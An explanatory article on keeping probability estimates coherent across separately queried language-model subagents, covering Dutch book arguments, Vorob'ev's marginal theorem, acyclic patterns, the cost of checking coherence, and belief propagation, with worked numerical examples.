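# Keeping beliefs consistent across separately queried models, instances and subagents

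## What does it mean for separately held beliefs to be consistent?

Many AI systems answer a question by running several language models, or one model several times, and combining the results. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it receives, and it will state a probability if asked. In a common design, an orchestrator, itself a run of a model, splits the user's question into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the replies. The subagents usually cannot see one another's work, so each reply may be sensible on its own while the replies together break the laws of probability. Philosophers and statisticians have studied failures of this kind since the 1920s, first in single bettors and later in groups, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

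Suppose a user asks whether a merger will close this year. The orchestrator asks one subagent for the probability that it will, and another, which has different documents, for the probability that it won't. Both answer 0.6. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the same numbers for a two-party election, where one component gives the Republican 0.6 and another gives the Democrat 0.6. If the user treats both of the merger probabilities as fair prices, a bookmaker can sell the user two tickets at $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the merger closes this year and one that pays $1 if it doesn't.

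| | Merger closes | Merger does not close |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on closing | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on not closing | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The user has paid $1.20 for a certain $1. (If the two probabilities had summed to less than one, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them.) Each subagent's 0.6 is a valid probability by itself, so nobody could find the fault without comparing the two.

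### Modules, instances and subagents

A module is any holder of beliefs that can be queried separately: a model, an instance or a subagent. An instance is one run of a model with its own context (the text it works from), which includes nothing from other runs unless someone passes it along. A subagent is a module to which an orchestrator has delegated part of a task. "Belief" means only the probability that a module states. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) make the same reservation in *Dutch Books for Language Models*: coherence is a property of a model's responses, whether or not those responses match anything that deserves to be called belief.

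Two instances of one model can give different answers even though they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns text into more text. The weights only fix a rule for getting from contexts to answers, and two instances with different contexts apply that rule to different inputs. Andrews and Sarkar put each forecasting question to a model in a separate session, to imitate a service where questions arrive from users with no shared context, and found that even details with no bearing on the forecast could raise incoherence by an order of magnitude.

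Chance also makes answers differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If someone estimates a probability by asking the same question twenty times and counting the yeses, the count will vary from one set of twenty to the next. Kotawala points out that such estimates are generally incoherent even when the long-run frequencies would be coherent. Sometimes the contexts also contain different evidence, and then the answers should differ.

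### Joint distributions and the coherent set

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables in play. Take two yes-or-no variables, whether the regulator approves the merger and whether the merger closes this year:

| | Closes | Does not close |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Regulator does not approve | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The four entries sum to one. A marginal is the distribution that the joint distribution implies over some of its variables, and adding up a row or a column gives its probabilities. Here approval has probability 0.70 and closing has 0.60. A conditional probability is the share of one event's probability in which another event also occurs. Given approval, the merger closes with probability 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.

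A set of probabilities is coherent when some single joint distribution could produce all of them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should we agree?*, extends this definition to groups whose members have opinions on different things. He calls the propositions a member has opinions on that member's agenda, and the group is coherent if one probability function covers every agenda and matches every member's probabilities. This definition works even when members have no questions in common, so it suits modules, which rarely receive the same list of questions.

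*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) also gives a geometric picture of coherence, taken from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. With the questions in a fixed order, the stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point, one per question. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for each question whose answer is yes in that world and a 0 for each no. The coherent set consists of all weighted averages of the worlds' points, where the weights are the worlds' probabilities. This set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

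For "closes" and "does not close" there are two possible worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent set is the line segment between them. The subagents' pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off that segment. With three questions (approval, closing, and both together) there are four possible worlds, and the coherent set is a tetrahedron. To be coherent, someone who gives 0.7 to approval and 0.6 to closing must give "both" a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It can't be higher than 0.6 because two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. It can't be lower than 0.3 because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the events must overlap by at least 0.3 to keep the total probability from exceeding 1.

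### De Finetti's theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the believer's stated probabilities, that loses the believer money whatever happens. The central theorem, which goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), is that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

One half of the proof needs only averages. Suppose the stated probabilities come from a joint distribution. Every ticket then costs exactly what it pays on average under that distribution, so each bet, and any package of bets, has an average gain of zero. A package that lost money in every world would have a negative average gain, so no such package exists.

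For the other half, suppose the stated point *p* lies outside the coherent set, and let *q* be the coherent point nearest to it. The bookmaker sets the stakes at *p* − *q*, which means selling the believer tickets on questions where the stated number is too high and buying tickets where it is too low. Because the coherent set is convex, a flat wall through *q*, at right angles to the line from *q* to *p*, has *p* on one side and no world on that side with it. Written out, with *w* for the point of any world, the believer's net gain satisfies

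(*p* − *q*) · (*w* − *p*) ≤ −‖*p* − *q*‖² < 0.

The loss in every world is at least the squared distance from *p* to the coherent set. In the merger case, *q* is (0.5, 0.5) and both stakes are 0.1. The tickets cost 0.12 and pay 0.10, so the loss is 0.02, which equals the squared distance, 0.1² + 0.1². Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the original loss of $0.20. Recent experiments on language models use distances like this to measure how incoherent a system is.

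Philosophers dispute what the theorem proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the standard objections: a person can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and would be sure to gain from the same incoherence if the bookmaker took the other side of each bet. Pettigrew adds that a sure loss on one sequence of bets is little evidence of irrationality if the same beliefs serve the person well everywhere else.

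When there are several believers, it also matters who bears the loss. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen, who thinks his wife is a pessimist about the weather. A bookmaker who bets with both of them can guarantee a loss to their joint bank account. Christensen thinks this doesn't show that either spouse is irrational, since two reasonable people may start from different assumptions. That seems right about spouses, but it is less reassuring for a system of subagents, where one user normally acts on all the answers and bears all the losses. Pettigrew draws roughly the same boundary in a sequel, also called *Should we agree?* (2022). His arguments require a group to be coherent only when it aims at the best total result for its members and has some means of reaching agreement.

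### Agreement, coherence, calibration and accuracy

Agreement concerns a single question. If two instances both give 0.6 to the merger's closing, they agree.

Coherence also covers logically related questions, so modules can be incoherent without ever contradicting each other on the same question. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the example that nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five. If one instance gives 0.3 to "taller than six feet" and another gives 0.2 to "taller than five feet" for the same person, no joint distribution fits both answers.

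Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match frequencies over many questions. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them happen. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do little to help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 0.3 chance of rain scores 0.21. Another forecaster who gives 0.9 before every wet day and 0.1 before every dry day scores 0.01. She is more accurate but badly calibrated, because it rains every time she says 0.9.

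Anyone can check agreement and coherence as soon as the forecasts arrive, but checking calibration and accuracy requires outcomes. Passing the early checks does not show that a forecaster will pass the later ones. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who would be badly wrong but still coherent, one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. This forecaster is coherent on any list of questions, because certainty about one possible world puts its forecasts exactly at that world's corner of the coherent set. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but that is a finding about those models and does not follow from the definitions.

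Agreement can mislead in the same way. Five instances that have all read the same mistaken press report might each give the merger a 0.95 probability of going through. Their estimates agree and are coherent, but the other four add no information to the first because all five rely on the same report. If only 60% of mergers in that position go through, all five instances are overconfident.

Incoherence does at least guarantee that a better set of probabilities was available. The pair (0.6, 0.6) has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not the merger closes, and moving both numbers to 0.5 reduces it to 0.50 in either case. Pettigrew's preferred argument for group coherence generalises this. Whenever a group's probabilities are incoherent, some coherent alternatives would serve the group better in total in every possible world, with each decision its members might face weighted by how likely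 they are to face it. Kotawala adds that the assumed logical relation must really hold, which matters in practice. If careless wording allowed both merger questions to resolve as yes, the same change would raise the error from 0.32 to 0.50.

Agreement is also not always worth pursuing, because it can require ignoring evidence. Pettigrew imagines Ada and Baz, who have opinions only about two independent tosses of a fair coin. Ada will see the first toss and Baz the second, and they cannot talk afterwards. A planner could keep them in agreement by telling both beforehand to ignore what they see. Each would then stay at 0.5 on both tosses, for a combined squared error of 1.0. If each instead updates on the toss they see, they disagree about both coins, but the combined error falls to 0.5. If they could talk, they could reduce it to zero. Pettigrew shows that when communication is impossible,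 agents should start from the same probabilities, update on their private evidence, and accept the resulting disagreement. Subagents with separate documents are often in the same position, so a mismatch between two of them may mean that each knows something the other lacks, and averaging their answers would lose that information.

### Graphs, trees and loops

How easy it is to clear up such mismatches depends largely on which modules share questions, and this can be drawn as a graph. Each module is a dot, or node, and a line, or edge, joins any two modules that share a question. Modules joined by an edge are neighbours. Suppose a legal subagent answers questions about approval and closing, a finance subagent about closing and the share price, and a third subagent about the share price and staff bonuses. Their graph is a chain of three nodes.

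A chain is the simplest kind of tree, which is a connected graph with exactly one route between any two nodes. If the third subagent also takes on the question about approval, it becomes a neighbour of the legal subagent. The graph then has a loop, because one can leave the legal subagent, pass through the other two and come back without retracing an edge. Some methods use the variables as nodes and join those that some module considers together, but "tree" and "loop" mean the same there. Modules whose lists do not overlap can also be logically linked, as with the two heights, or with the four specialists in Kotawala's paper whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 2.5. A graph that leaves out such links makes the system look simpler than it is.

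Modules are locally consistent when each is coherent by itself and those that share a question agree on it. They are globally coherent when all their probabilities fit a single joint distribution. The two merger subagents fail even the local test. A coherent module that gives 0.6 to "does not close" must give 0.4 to "closes", so an orchestrator that compared the two replies would find the disagreement. Comparing modules that share a question takes little computation, but checking a whole system against one joint distribution can take a great deal, because thirty yes-or-no questions already have more than a billion combinations of answers. Designers therefore have good reason to repair beliefs locally, by finding two neighbouring modules that differ, settling the difference and going on to the next pair.

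Global coherence implies local consistency, because a single joint distribution gives each shared question only one probability. The open question is when local repair is enough, that is, when making each module agree with its neighbours ensures that one joint distribution could produce all of their probabilities.

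## When do beliefs that agree pairwise fit into one joint distribution?

Local repair can fail with only three modules. Suppose three cafés, A, B and C, compete for customers on a small street, and an orchestrator wants to know which of them will still be open in a year. It gives each pair of cafés to a different subagent. Every subagent gives each of its cafés a 0.5 chance of survival, and concludes that the two are such close rivals that exactly one will survive with probability 0.8. All three subagents therefore hold the same table for their own pair:

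| | Second café open | Second café closed |
|---|---|---|
| First café open | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First café closed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each table is a valid joint distribution over two variables. Each café appears in two tables, and both give it a 0.5 probability of being open, so an orchestrator that compares the subagents two at a time will find no inconsistency. But no joint distribution over all three cafés has these tables as its marginals. Each café is either open or closed, so at least two of the three must be in the same state, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. So the probabilities that the pairs differ can sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.4. Suppose a user buys three tickets at $0.80 each, one for each pair, and each ticket pays $1 if its pair differs. The user spends $2.40 and gets back at most $2.

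Any two of the tables fit together. If the orchestrator keeps only the table for A and B and the table for B and C, some joint distributions match both, but in all of them A and C differ with probability at most 0.4. The third subagent's 0.8 is therefore impossible given the other two tables, even though that subagent agrees with each of the others on the one café they share.

Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, use an extreme version in which every pair differs with certainty, a toy case of what physicists call frustration. They also list all the inequalities that three such tables must satisfy. Write *d* for the probability that two variables differ. Once the overlaps agree, the list comes down to

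*d*(AB) + *d*(BC) + *d*(AC) ≤ 2,

together with the requirement that none of the three exceeds the sum of the other two. That requirement catches a different mistake. If A and B differ with probability 0.1, and so do B and C, then A and C can't differ with probability 0.5.

Jha and Nechita also calculated how often random tables that agree pairwise have a joint distribution. When every variable has probability 0.5 and the rest of each table is drawn uniformly from the values the overlaps allow, only a third of the triples have one. If the variables share a probability of a third or less, half do. Language models don't draw their tables uniformly, so these figures don't predict a failure rate, but they suggest that agreeing pairwise is weak evidence of global coherence. Tables that pass the pairwise test are called pseudomarginals, whether or not a joint distribution exists.

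### Vorob'ev's theorem

In probability theory, the marginal problem is to determine whether distributions over several overlapping sets of variables are all marginals of some joint distribution. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev came to it from game theory, according to *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014). *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) dates the announcement of his answer to 1959 and the published proof to 1962. The condition in his theorem depends only on which variables each module holds, not on the probabilities it gives them. Pairwise consistency guarantees a joint distribution exactly when the pattern of overlaps among these sets of variables is acyclic.

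Every pairwise consistent collection of tables on an acyclic pattern fits into a joint distribution. A cyclic pattern has at least one pairwise consistent collection that does not, though others may.

Two modules are pairwise consistent only if they give the same joint distribution over all the variables they share. Suppose two subagents both study cafés A and B, and both give each café 0.5. If one is certain that the cafés will have the same outcome and the other is certain that they will have different outcomes, the subagents contradict each other even though they agree about each café separately.

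A pattern is acyclic if it has the running intersection property, which means its modules have an order where, for each module after the first, the variables it shares with earlier modules all occur together in a single earlier module. The merger subagents have such an order, with the legal one (approval and closing) first, the finance one (closing and share price) second, and the one with share price and bonuses third. Each subagent after the first shares one variable with the one just before it. The café subagents have no such order, because the last one always holds two cafés that have both appeared before, but in different modules.

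*Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (Budroni, Miklin and Chaves, 2016) describes an equivalent test, Graham's algorithm, which can be run on a list of modules. The algorithm deletes every variable that only one module holds, and any module whose remaining variables all belong to another module. It repeats these steps until neither applies. The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left.

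The test also shows that some loops are harmless. Suppose three subagents each answer whether the merger closes, and each also answers one question that the others don't. In a graph that joins modules with a shared question, they form a triangle. Graham's algorithm first deletes the three private questions, which leaves three copies of the same single variable, and then deletes those too, so the pattern is acyclic. The pattern is always acyclic if the graph of modules is a tree, but if the graph has a loop, the answer depends on which variables the modules in the loop share.

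Adding a module can also make a cyclic pattern acyclic. If a fourth subagent held a full table over all three cafés, the pattern would pass Graham's test. That subagent couldn't agree with all of the other three, so comparing subagents in pairs would reveal the inconsistency.

### Building the joint distribution step by step

The proof that acyclic patterns are safe gives a recipe for the joint distribution. Take the legal subagent's table for approval and closing from the merger example, with entries 0.55, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, which gives closing a probability of 0.6. Suppose the finance subagent also gives closing 0.6, and thinks the share price will rise with probability 0.75 if the merger closes and 0.25 if it doesn't. The two tables combine by the formula

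P(approval, closing, price) = P(approval, closing) × P(closing, price) / P(closing).

The division turns the finance table into the probability of a price rise given closing, so each of the legal subagent's entries simply splits in two:

| | Price rises | Price does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, closes | 0.4125 | 0.1375 |
| Approved, does not close | 0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| Not approved, closes | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
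| Not approved, does not close | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

Each row sums to the legal subagent's original entry. The rows in which the merger closes add up to 0.45 and 0.15, the finance subagent's numbers. The third subagent's beliefs can be added in the same way. If it agrees with the finance subagent that a price rise has probability 0.55, and gives bonuses a 0.8 chance after a rise, the top left entry splits into 0.33 with bonuses and 0.0825 without.

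Each new module must agree with the distribution built so far on all the variables they share. On an acyclic pattern, those variables all belong to one earlier module, and the pairwise check has already compared the two. This construction fails on the café pattern. Combining the table for A and B with the table for B and C produces a distribution in which A and C differ with probability 0.32. The last subagent's table would have to match that distribution on A and C, but no pairwise check tested whether it does.

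The formula gives only one of many possible joint distributions. In the merger example, the probability of "approved and the price rises" could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.55 given the tables, and the formula gives 0.45. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that, for two tables, the formula gives the joint distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds the least information beyond the tables. Using it in effect assumes that approval and the share price are independent once you know whether the merger closes. That assumption may be false, and the subagents' agreement is not evidence for it.

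Proving the other half of the theorem requires a failing example for every cyclic pattern. To construct one, Atserias and Kolaitis first remove variables until one of two shapes remains.

Beliefs that agree pairwise can fail to fit into one joint distribution when the modules form a ring, with each module holding two neighbouring variables. Suppose every module gives each of its variables probability 0.5, so modules that share a variable agree on it. All the modules but one are certain that their two variables are equal, and the remaining module is certain that its two differ. The equalities around the ring imply that all the variables are equal, which contradicts the remaining module's belief.

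In the other shape there are *n* variables and *n* modules, and each module leaves out a different variable. Each variable takes one of *n* − 1 values, from 0 to *n* − 2. All modules but one are certain that their variables add up to a multiple of *n* − 1, and the remaining module is certain that its total leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* − 1. Any two modules agree on the variables they share, because each has one further variable that can bring its total to the required remainder. But no joint distribution fits all the modules. Each variable belongs to *n* − 1 modules, so the sum of all the modules' totals must be a multiple of *n* − 1, while the modules' beliefs imply that it leaves a remainder of 1. When *n* is large, any two modules share nearly all of their variables, so even large overlaps don't guarantee that a joint distribution exists.

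### The same condition in databases and physics

Database researchers found this condition again about twenty years later. Their tables list facts instead of probabilities, and two tables are consistent if they contain the same entries in the columns they share. The question is whether one big table exists from which each of the smaller ones can be recovered by deleting columns. Consider three small tables, with two rows each:

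| Columns | Rows |
|---|---|
| A, B | 00 and 11 |
| B, C | 01 and 10 |
| A, C | 00 and 11 |

Every column contains both a 0 and a 1, so the tables are pairwise consistent. But the big table can't have any rows, because each row would need A equal to B, B different from C, and A equal to C, which is impossible. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in 1983 that pairwise consistency guarantees a joint table exactly when the pattern of columns is acyclic. According to Atserias and Kolaitis, the four apparently didn't know of Vorob'ev's work.

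Atserias and Kolaitis proved a theorem that generalizes both results. They attach a value to each row, which is true or false for an ordinary database and a non-negative number for a probability. The values must come from a positive semiring, a system with addition and multiplication in which non-zero values never add or multiply to zero. The same condition applies for every positive semiring, provided that tables count as equal when they differ only by a constant factor.

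*Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) reports that without that allowance, acyclicity is still necessary but no longer always sufficient. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (2023) identifies the additional requirement that whenever a list of row totals and a list of column totals have the same sum, some table must have exactly those totals. Probabilities meet this requirement, since multiplying each row total by each column total gives such a table.

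Physicists call this obstruction contextuality. Some quantum measurements can't be made together, so an experiment produces a separate table for each set of measurements that can. The tables agree on their overlaps, but sometimes no joint distribution fits them all, and Bell's theorem gives a famous case. Samson Abramsky and Adam Brandenburger described such cases with sheaf theory, the mathematics of when data on overlapping patches can be glued into data on the whole. In their terms, the café tables are local data that agree on every overlap but can't be glued into a whole.

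*Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (2011) explains the name by noting that a joint distribution becomes easy to find if it may depend on which variables one asks about together. For the cafés, this would mean treating "A, as judged alongside B" and "A, as judged alongside C" as two different variables. This describes a language model fairly well, since its answers depend on context, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether café A will be open.

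### When each answer has one owner

Vorob'ev's theorem assumes that modules already agree wherever they overlap, but many agent systems don't check this. In these systems, each question has one owner, and the orchestrator copies the owner's probability into the final answer. Kotawala calls this design owner-selected aggregation. According to Kotawala's product-structure dichotomy, from May 2026, local coherence in this design guarantees global coherence for all possible answers exactly when no constraint ties the modules together. A constraint ties modules together if it rules out some combination of answers that each module could coherently give by itself.

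If no such constraint exists, the coherent set for the whole system is the product of the modules' coherent sets, so any combination of coherent points, one from each module, is coherent for the system. For example, one module's 0.3 for rain in Lima is consistent with another's 0.6 for the merger, and would be with any other probability for it. The squared distance to the system's coherent set is the sum of the modules' squared distances to theirs, so repairing each module separately gives the same result as repairing everything at once.

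For the converse, suppose a constraint rules out some list of answers *r*, even though each module's portion of *r* is coherent by itself. If each module gives its portion, local repair changes nothing because each portion is already coherent, and the orchestrator reassembles the incoherent *r*. The merger subagents' (0.6, 0.6) is the simplest example. This argument proves only that failing answers exist; Kotawala found experimentally that current models often produce them.

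The two theorems are compatible, even though the chain of merger subagents passes Vorob'ev's test and fails Kotawala's. It fails because Kotawala counts a shared question as a constraint that its copies must be equal. Suppose the legal subagent gives closing a probability of 0.6 and "approved and closes" 0.55, while the finance subagent, which owns the question about closing, gives it 0.3. Each subagent is coherent, but the orchestrator copies 0.3 for closing and 0.55 for "approved and closes", which is impossible. If the subagents first agree on one distribution for closing, and each holds a full table that includes it, Vorob'ev's theorem applies and their beliefs fit into one joint distribution.

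The theorems also differ in what they assume each module specifies. Vorob'ev's modules each specify a full distribution over their variables, and are linked only by the variables they share. Kotawala's may give only separate probabilities, and logic can link questions that no two modules have in common. Kotawala's four specialists, whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to 2.5, share no variables. Their pattern is therefore trivially acyclic, and Vorob'ev's theorem supplies a joint distribution, but one in which several of the outcomes can happen at once. Treating mutual exclusivity as a fifth module fixes this. That module covers all four variables and gives probability zero to every forbidden combination. No such distribution can match four probabilities that sum to 2.5, so the failure now appears as a disagreement between modules.

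Kotawala also points out that averaging avoids the problem. If every module answers every question coherently, the average of their answers is coherent too, because the set of coherent answers is convex. But with *k* modules this takes *k* times as many answers, and dividing up the questions was meant to avoid that extra work.

### What it costs to check

If the pattern is acyclic, comparing full tables pairwise is enough to tell whether they are globally coherent. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2016) describes a general method for any other pattern. It treats the probability of each combination of values as an unknown. The unknowns can't be negative, and they must add up to the probabilities in the modules' tables. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly, and it has a solution exactly when the tables are globally coherent.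 If there is no solution, the computation can produce an inequality that the tables violate, as *Causal Compatibility Inequalities Admitting Quantum Violations in the Triangle Structure* (2017) explains. For the cafés there are eight unknowns, and the inequality is the one that caps the sum at 2, which a bookmaker can also use to work out which tickets to sell.

This is practical for a fixed, small pattern, even a cyclic one. With three variables of ten possible values each, the program has a thousand unknowns. It becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of unknowns.

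Jha and Nechita cite Itamar Pitowsky's result that deciding whether a joint distribution exists for yes-or-no variables, given their single and pairwise probabilities, is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. So no method can answer the question quickly in every case unless P = NP, meaning that all such problems can be solved quickly.

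*Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) describes a proof by Honeyman, Ladner and Yannakakis for databases that makes the reason easy to see. The proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The same problem arises in timetabling. Suppose a company must schedule each of many meetings for the morning, afternoon or evening, and some pairs of meetings share a participant. For each such pair, one module is certain that the two meetings are at different times, and gives each of the six possible arrangements a probability of 1/6.

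Every table then gives each meeting a 1/3 chance of each slot, so the modules all agree. If some joint distribution matches every table, any combination of slots to which it gives positive probability is a timetable without clashes. Conversely, randomly permuting the three slots of such a timetable gives a joint distribution that matches every table. Checking global coherence here is therefore as hard as deciding whether a timetable without clashes exists, and the modules agree whether or not one does.

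NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real systems will be much easier to check. It also doesn't imply that one must try every combination. But even with coherent answers, an orchestrator could struggle to work out what they imply about a new question. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) shows that finding the tightest possible range for the probability that at least one of several events happens, given partial information about them, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

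If the tables contain counts, the joint table may need to match them exactly using only whole numbers. Atserias and Kolaitis show that deciding whether such a table exists is NP-complete on every cyclic pattern, including the triangle, when the number of variables is fixed and the number of values they can take grows. *The Complexity of Three-Way Statistical Tables* proves that the triangle problem remains NP-complete when one of the three variables has only three values. For modules that report probabilities, the linear program is enough because the joint table can contain fractions.

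Many cyclic patterns with a large number of variables are still manageable, because a designer can add groups of variables that fill in the loops, as Budroni and colleagues do to speed up their calculations. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables might form a ring, with a module for each neighbouring pair. The full linear program has more than a billion unknowns. But lines drawn across the ring can divide it into 28 triangles, and the pattern of triangles is acyclic. The program then needs only a distribution for each triangle, which takes 28 × 8 = 224 unknowns. Neighbouring triangles must agree, and the distributions must match every module's table. The saving shrinks as loops interlock, because the groups needed to fill them in get larger. If every variable shares a module with every other, the only group that works contains all thirty, and the program again has more than a billion unknowns.

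## How does belief propagation work, and when does it settle in a network with loops?

Belief propagation computes the probabilities at each node of a network by passing short messages between neighbours, so no node has to handle a table over all the variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982 for networks without loops. Because each step uses only messages from a node's neighbours, the method is a good test of the limits of purely local updating.

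In belief propagation, each module contributes a factor, a table that gives a non-negative weight to each combination of values of a few variables. The joint distribution is the product of all the factors, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It exists unless the product is zero for every combination of values. In the marginal problem, by contrast, each module states probabilities, and a joint distribution that fits them may not exist.

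Used as factors, the three café tables give a weight of 0.001 to each of the two combinations in which all the cafés have the same outcome, and 0.016 to each of the other six. The weights total 0.098, so each pair of cafés differs with probability 0.064/0.098, or about 0.65. These probabilities are coherent, but they differ from the 0.8 that each subagent stated. The remaining problem is how to compute the marginals without summing over every combination of values.

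### Messages and the exclusion rule

A factor graph has one node for each variable and one for each factor, with an edge between each factor and every variable in its table. Mooij and Kappen (2007) give the two update rules in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*. A variable sends a factor the product of the messages from its other factors. To send a message to a variable, a factor multiplies its table by the messages from its other variables and sums over those variables' values.

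If no factor covers more than two variables, the two rules combine into one. The message from node *i* to its neighbour *j* is

*m*(*i*→*j*)(*x*ⱼ) ∝ Σ over *x*ᵢ of ψᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) · ψᵢ(*x*ᵢ) · ∏ over *k* ≠ *j* of *m*(*k*→*i*)(*x*ᵢ).

Here ψᵢⱼ is the factor that links the two nodes, ψᵢ is node *i*'s own evidence, and *k* runs over the neighbours of *i*. The sign ∝ means that one rescales the result to sum to one. A node's belief is its own evidence times all the incoming messages:

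*b*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ∝ ψᵢ(*x*ᵢ) · ∏ over all *k* of *m*(*k*→*i*)(*x*ᵢ).

The product in the message formula omits *k* = *j*, so a message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour sent.

Suppose three villages, A, B and C, lie in that order along a power line, and we want to know which of them have lost power. The factor for each pair of adjacent villages has weight 0.8 if both have power or both have lost it, and 0.2 otherwise. The only evidence is a phone call from A, which makes the probability of an outage there 0.9.

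The message from A to B gives the probability of an outage as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which becomes B's belief. The message from B to C gives 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which becomes C's belief. C has no evidence of its own and no other neighbour, so its message back to B is 0.5, and multiplying by it does not change B's belief.

Now suppose C breaks the rule and returns its whole belief. The link turns C's 0.644 into 0.644 × 0.8 + 0.356 × 0.2 = 0.586. B multiplies this into its belief, which gives weights of 0.74 × 0.586 = 0.434 for an outage and 0.26 × 0.414 = 0.108 against. B's probability rises to about 0.80, although nobody has learned anything new. If B and C keep exchanging whole beliefs, B ends up at about 0.82.

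The first rise, to 0.80, is what B would compute if somebody in C had phoned with independent evidence worth 0.644. B can't tell which case it is in using only the message. Agents that trade conclusions in prose can make the same mistake, since a written conclusion doesn't distinguish what its author found from what they were told.

### Why the algorithm is exact on trees

Cutting the edge between neighbouring nodes *i* and *j* splits a tree into two separate parts. For each value of *x*ⱼ, the message from *i* to *j* gives the total weight, up to rescaling, of all combinations of values on *i*'s side of the cut.

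One can check this by working inwards from the leaves, the nodes with only one neighbour. A leaf has only its own evidence to sum over, so its message is correct. Any other node receives summaries of separate branches. The total weight of separate branches is the product of their totals, so the node's outgoing message is correct if its incoming messages are. A node's belief is the product of the summaries of all its branches, so it equals the exact marginal.

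In a tree, if all nodes update at once, the beliefs are exact after as many rounds as there are edges between the two most distant nodes. Two sweeps, one from the leaves to a chosen node and one back out, also make the beliefs exact. For a chain of thirty yes-or-no variables, the two sweeps take 58 messages instead of a sum over about a billion combinations.

If subagents communicate only with an orchestrator, the network is a star, which is a tree. Belief propagation would be exact on this network if each subagent's evidence were independent of the others' given the orchestrator's variable. If two subagents had read the same source, that would add a link that the star leaves out.

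Grouping variables into clusters can make belief propagation exact again in a network with loops. In a junction tree, every factor fits inside some cluster, and the clusters form a tree with the running intersection property. The clusters exchange messages in the same way, except that each message is a table over all the variables the two clusters share. The triangles that fill in the ring of thirty variables form a junction tree.

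A cluster's table doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable added to the cluster. An 11 × 11 grid, in which each variable is linked to the ones beside, above and below it, needs a cluster of at least 12 variables, whose table has 4,096 entries. A 100 × 100 grid needs a cluster of at least 101 variables, whose table would have more than 10³⁰ entries, too many for any computer to store.

### What happens in a loop

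Loopy belief propagation, an alternative that takes less computation, runs the same updates and ignores the loops. In 1988 Pearl warned that "messages may circulate indefinitely around the loops", though he also recommended the method as an approximation. Interest grew in the 1990s, after engineers built turbo codes, which correct transmission errors at close to the theoretical limit. The decoding algorithm for these codes turned out to be equivalent to loopy belief propagation.

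Suppose another power line, with the same weights, joins C to A. In the third round of updates, messages that derive from A's phone call come back to A from both directions, each giving an outage 0.586. They raise A's belief from 0.90 to 0.948, and further rounds take it to 0.950, where it stays. The exclusion rule stops a message from turning straight back, but it can't stop one from going all the way round. (The exact marginal for A is still 0.9.)

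*Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures* (Tatikonda and Jordan, 2002) analyses this with a computation tree, which unrolls the network from one node. The tree contains every path of *n* steps that starts at that node and never goes straight back along the link it just took. After *n* rounds of loopy belief propagation, the node's belief equals the exact marginal at the root of this tree. For the three villages and three rounds, the tree is a row of seven nodes: A, C, B, A, C, B, A. The root is the middle A. Each A has its own copy of the phone call, so 0.948 is the correct belief for a network in which three people phoned.

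More rounds make the tree deeper. The initial messages enter only at the leaves, so if the leaves' influence on the root fades with distance, the beliefs converge whatever those messages were. Tatikonda and Jordan make this precise with Gibbs measures, a term from statistical physics for joint distributions that fit a given set of local factors. An infinite tree can have several Gibbs measures, because conditions at its far edge may affect the root however far away they are. If the tree has only one, loopy belief propagation converges from any initial messages.

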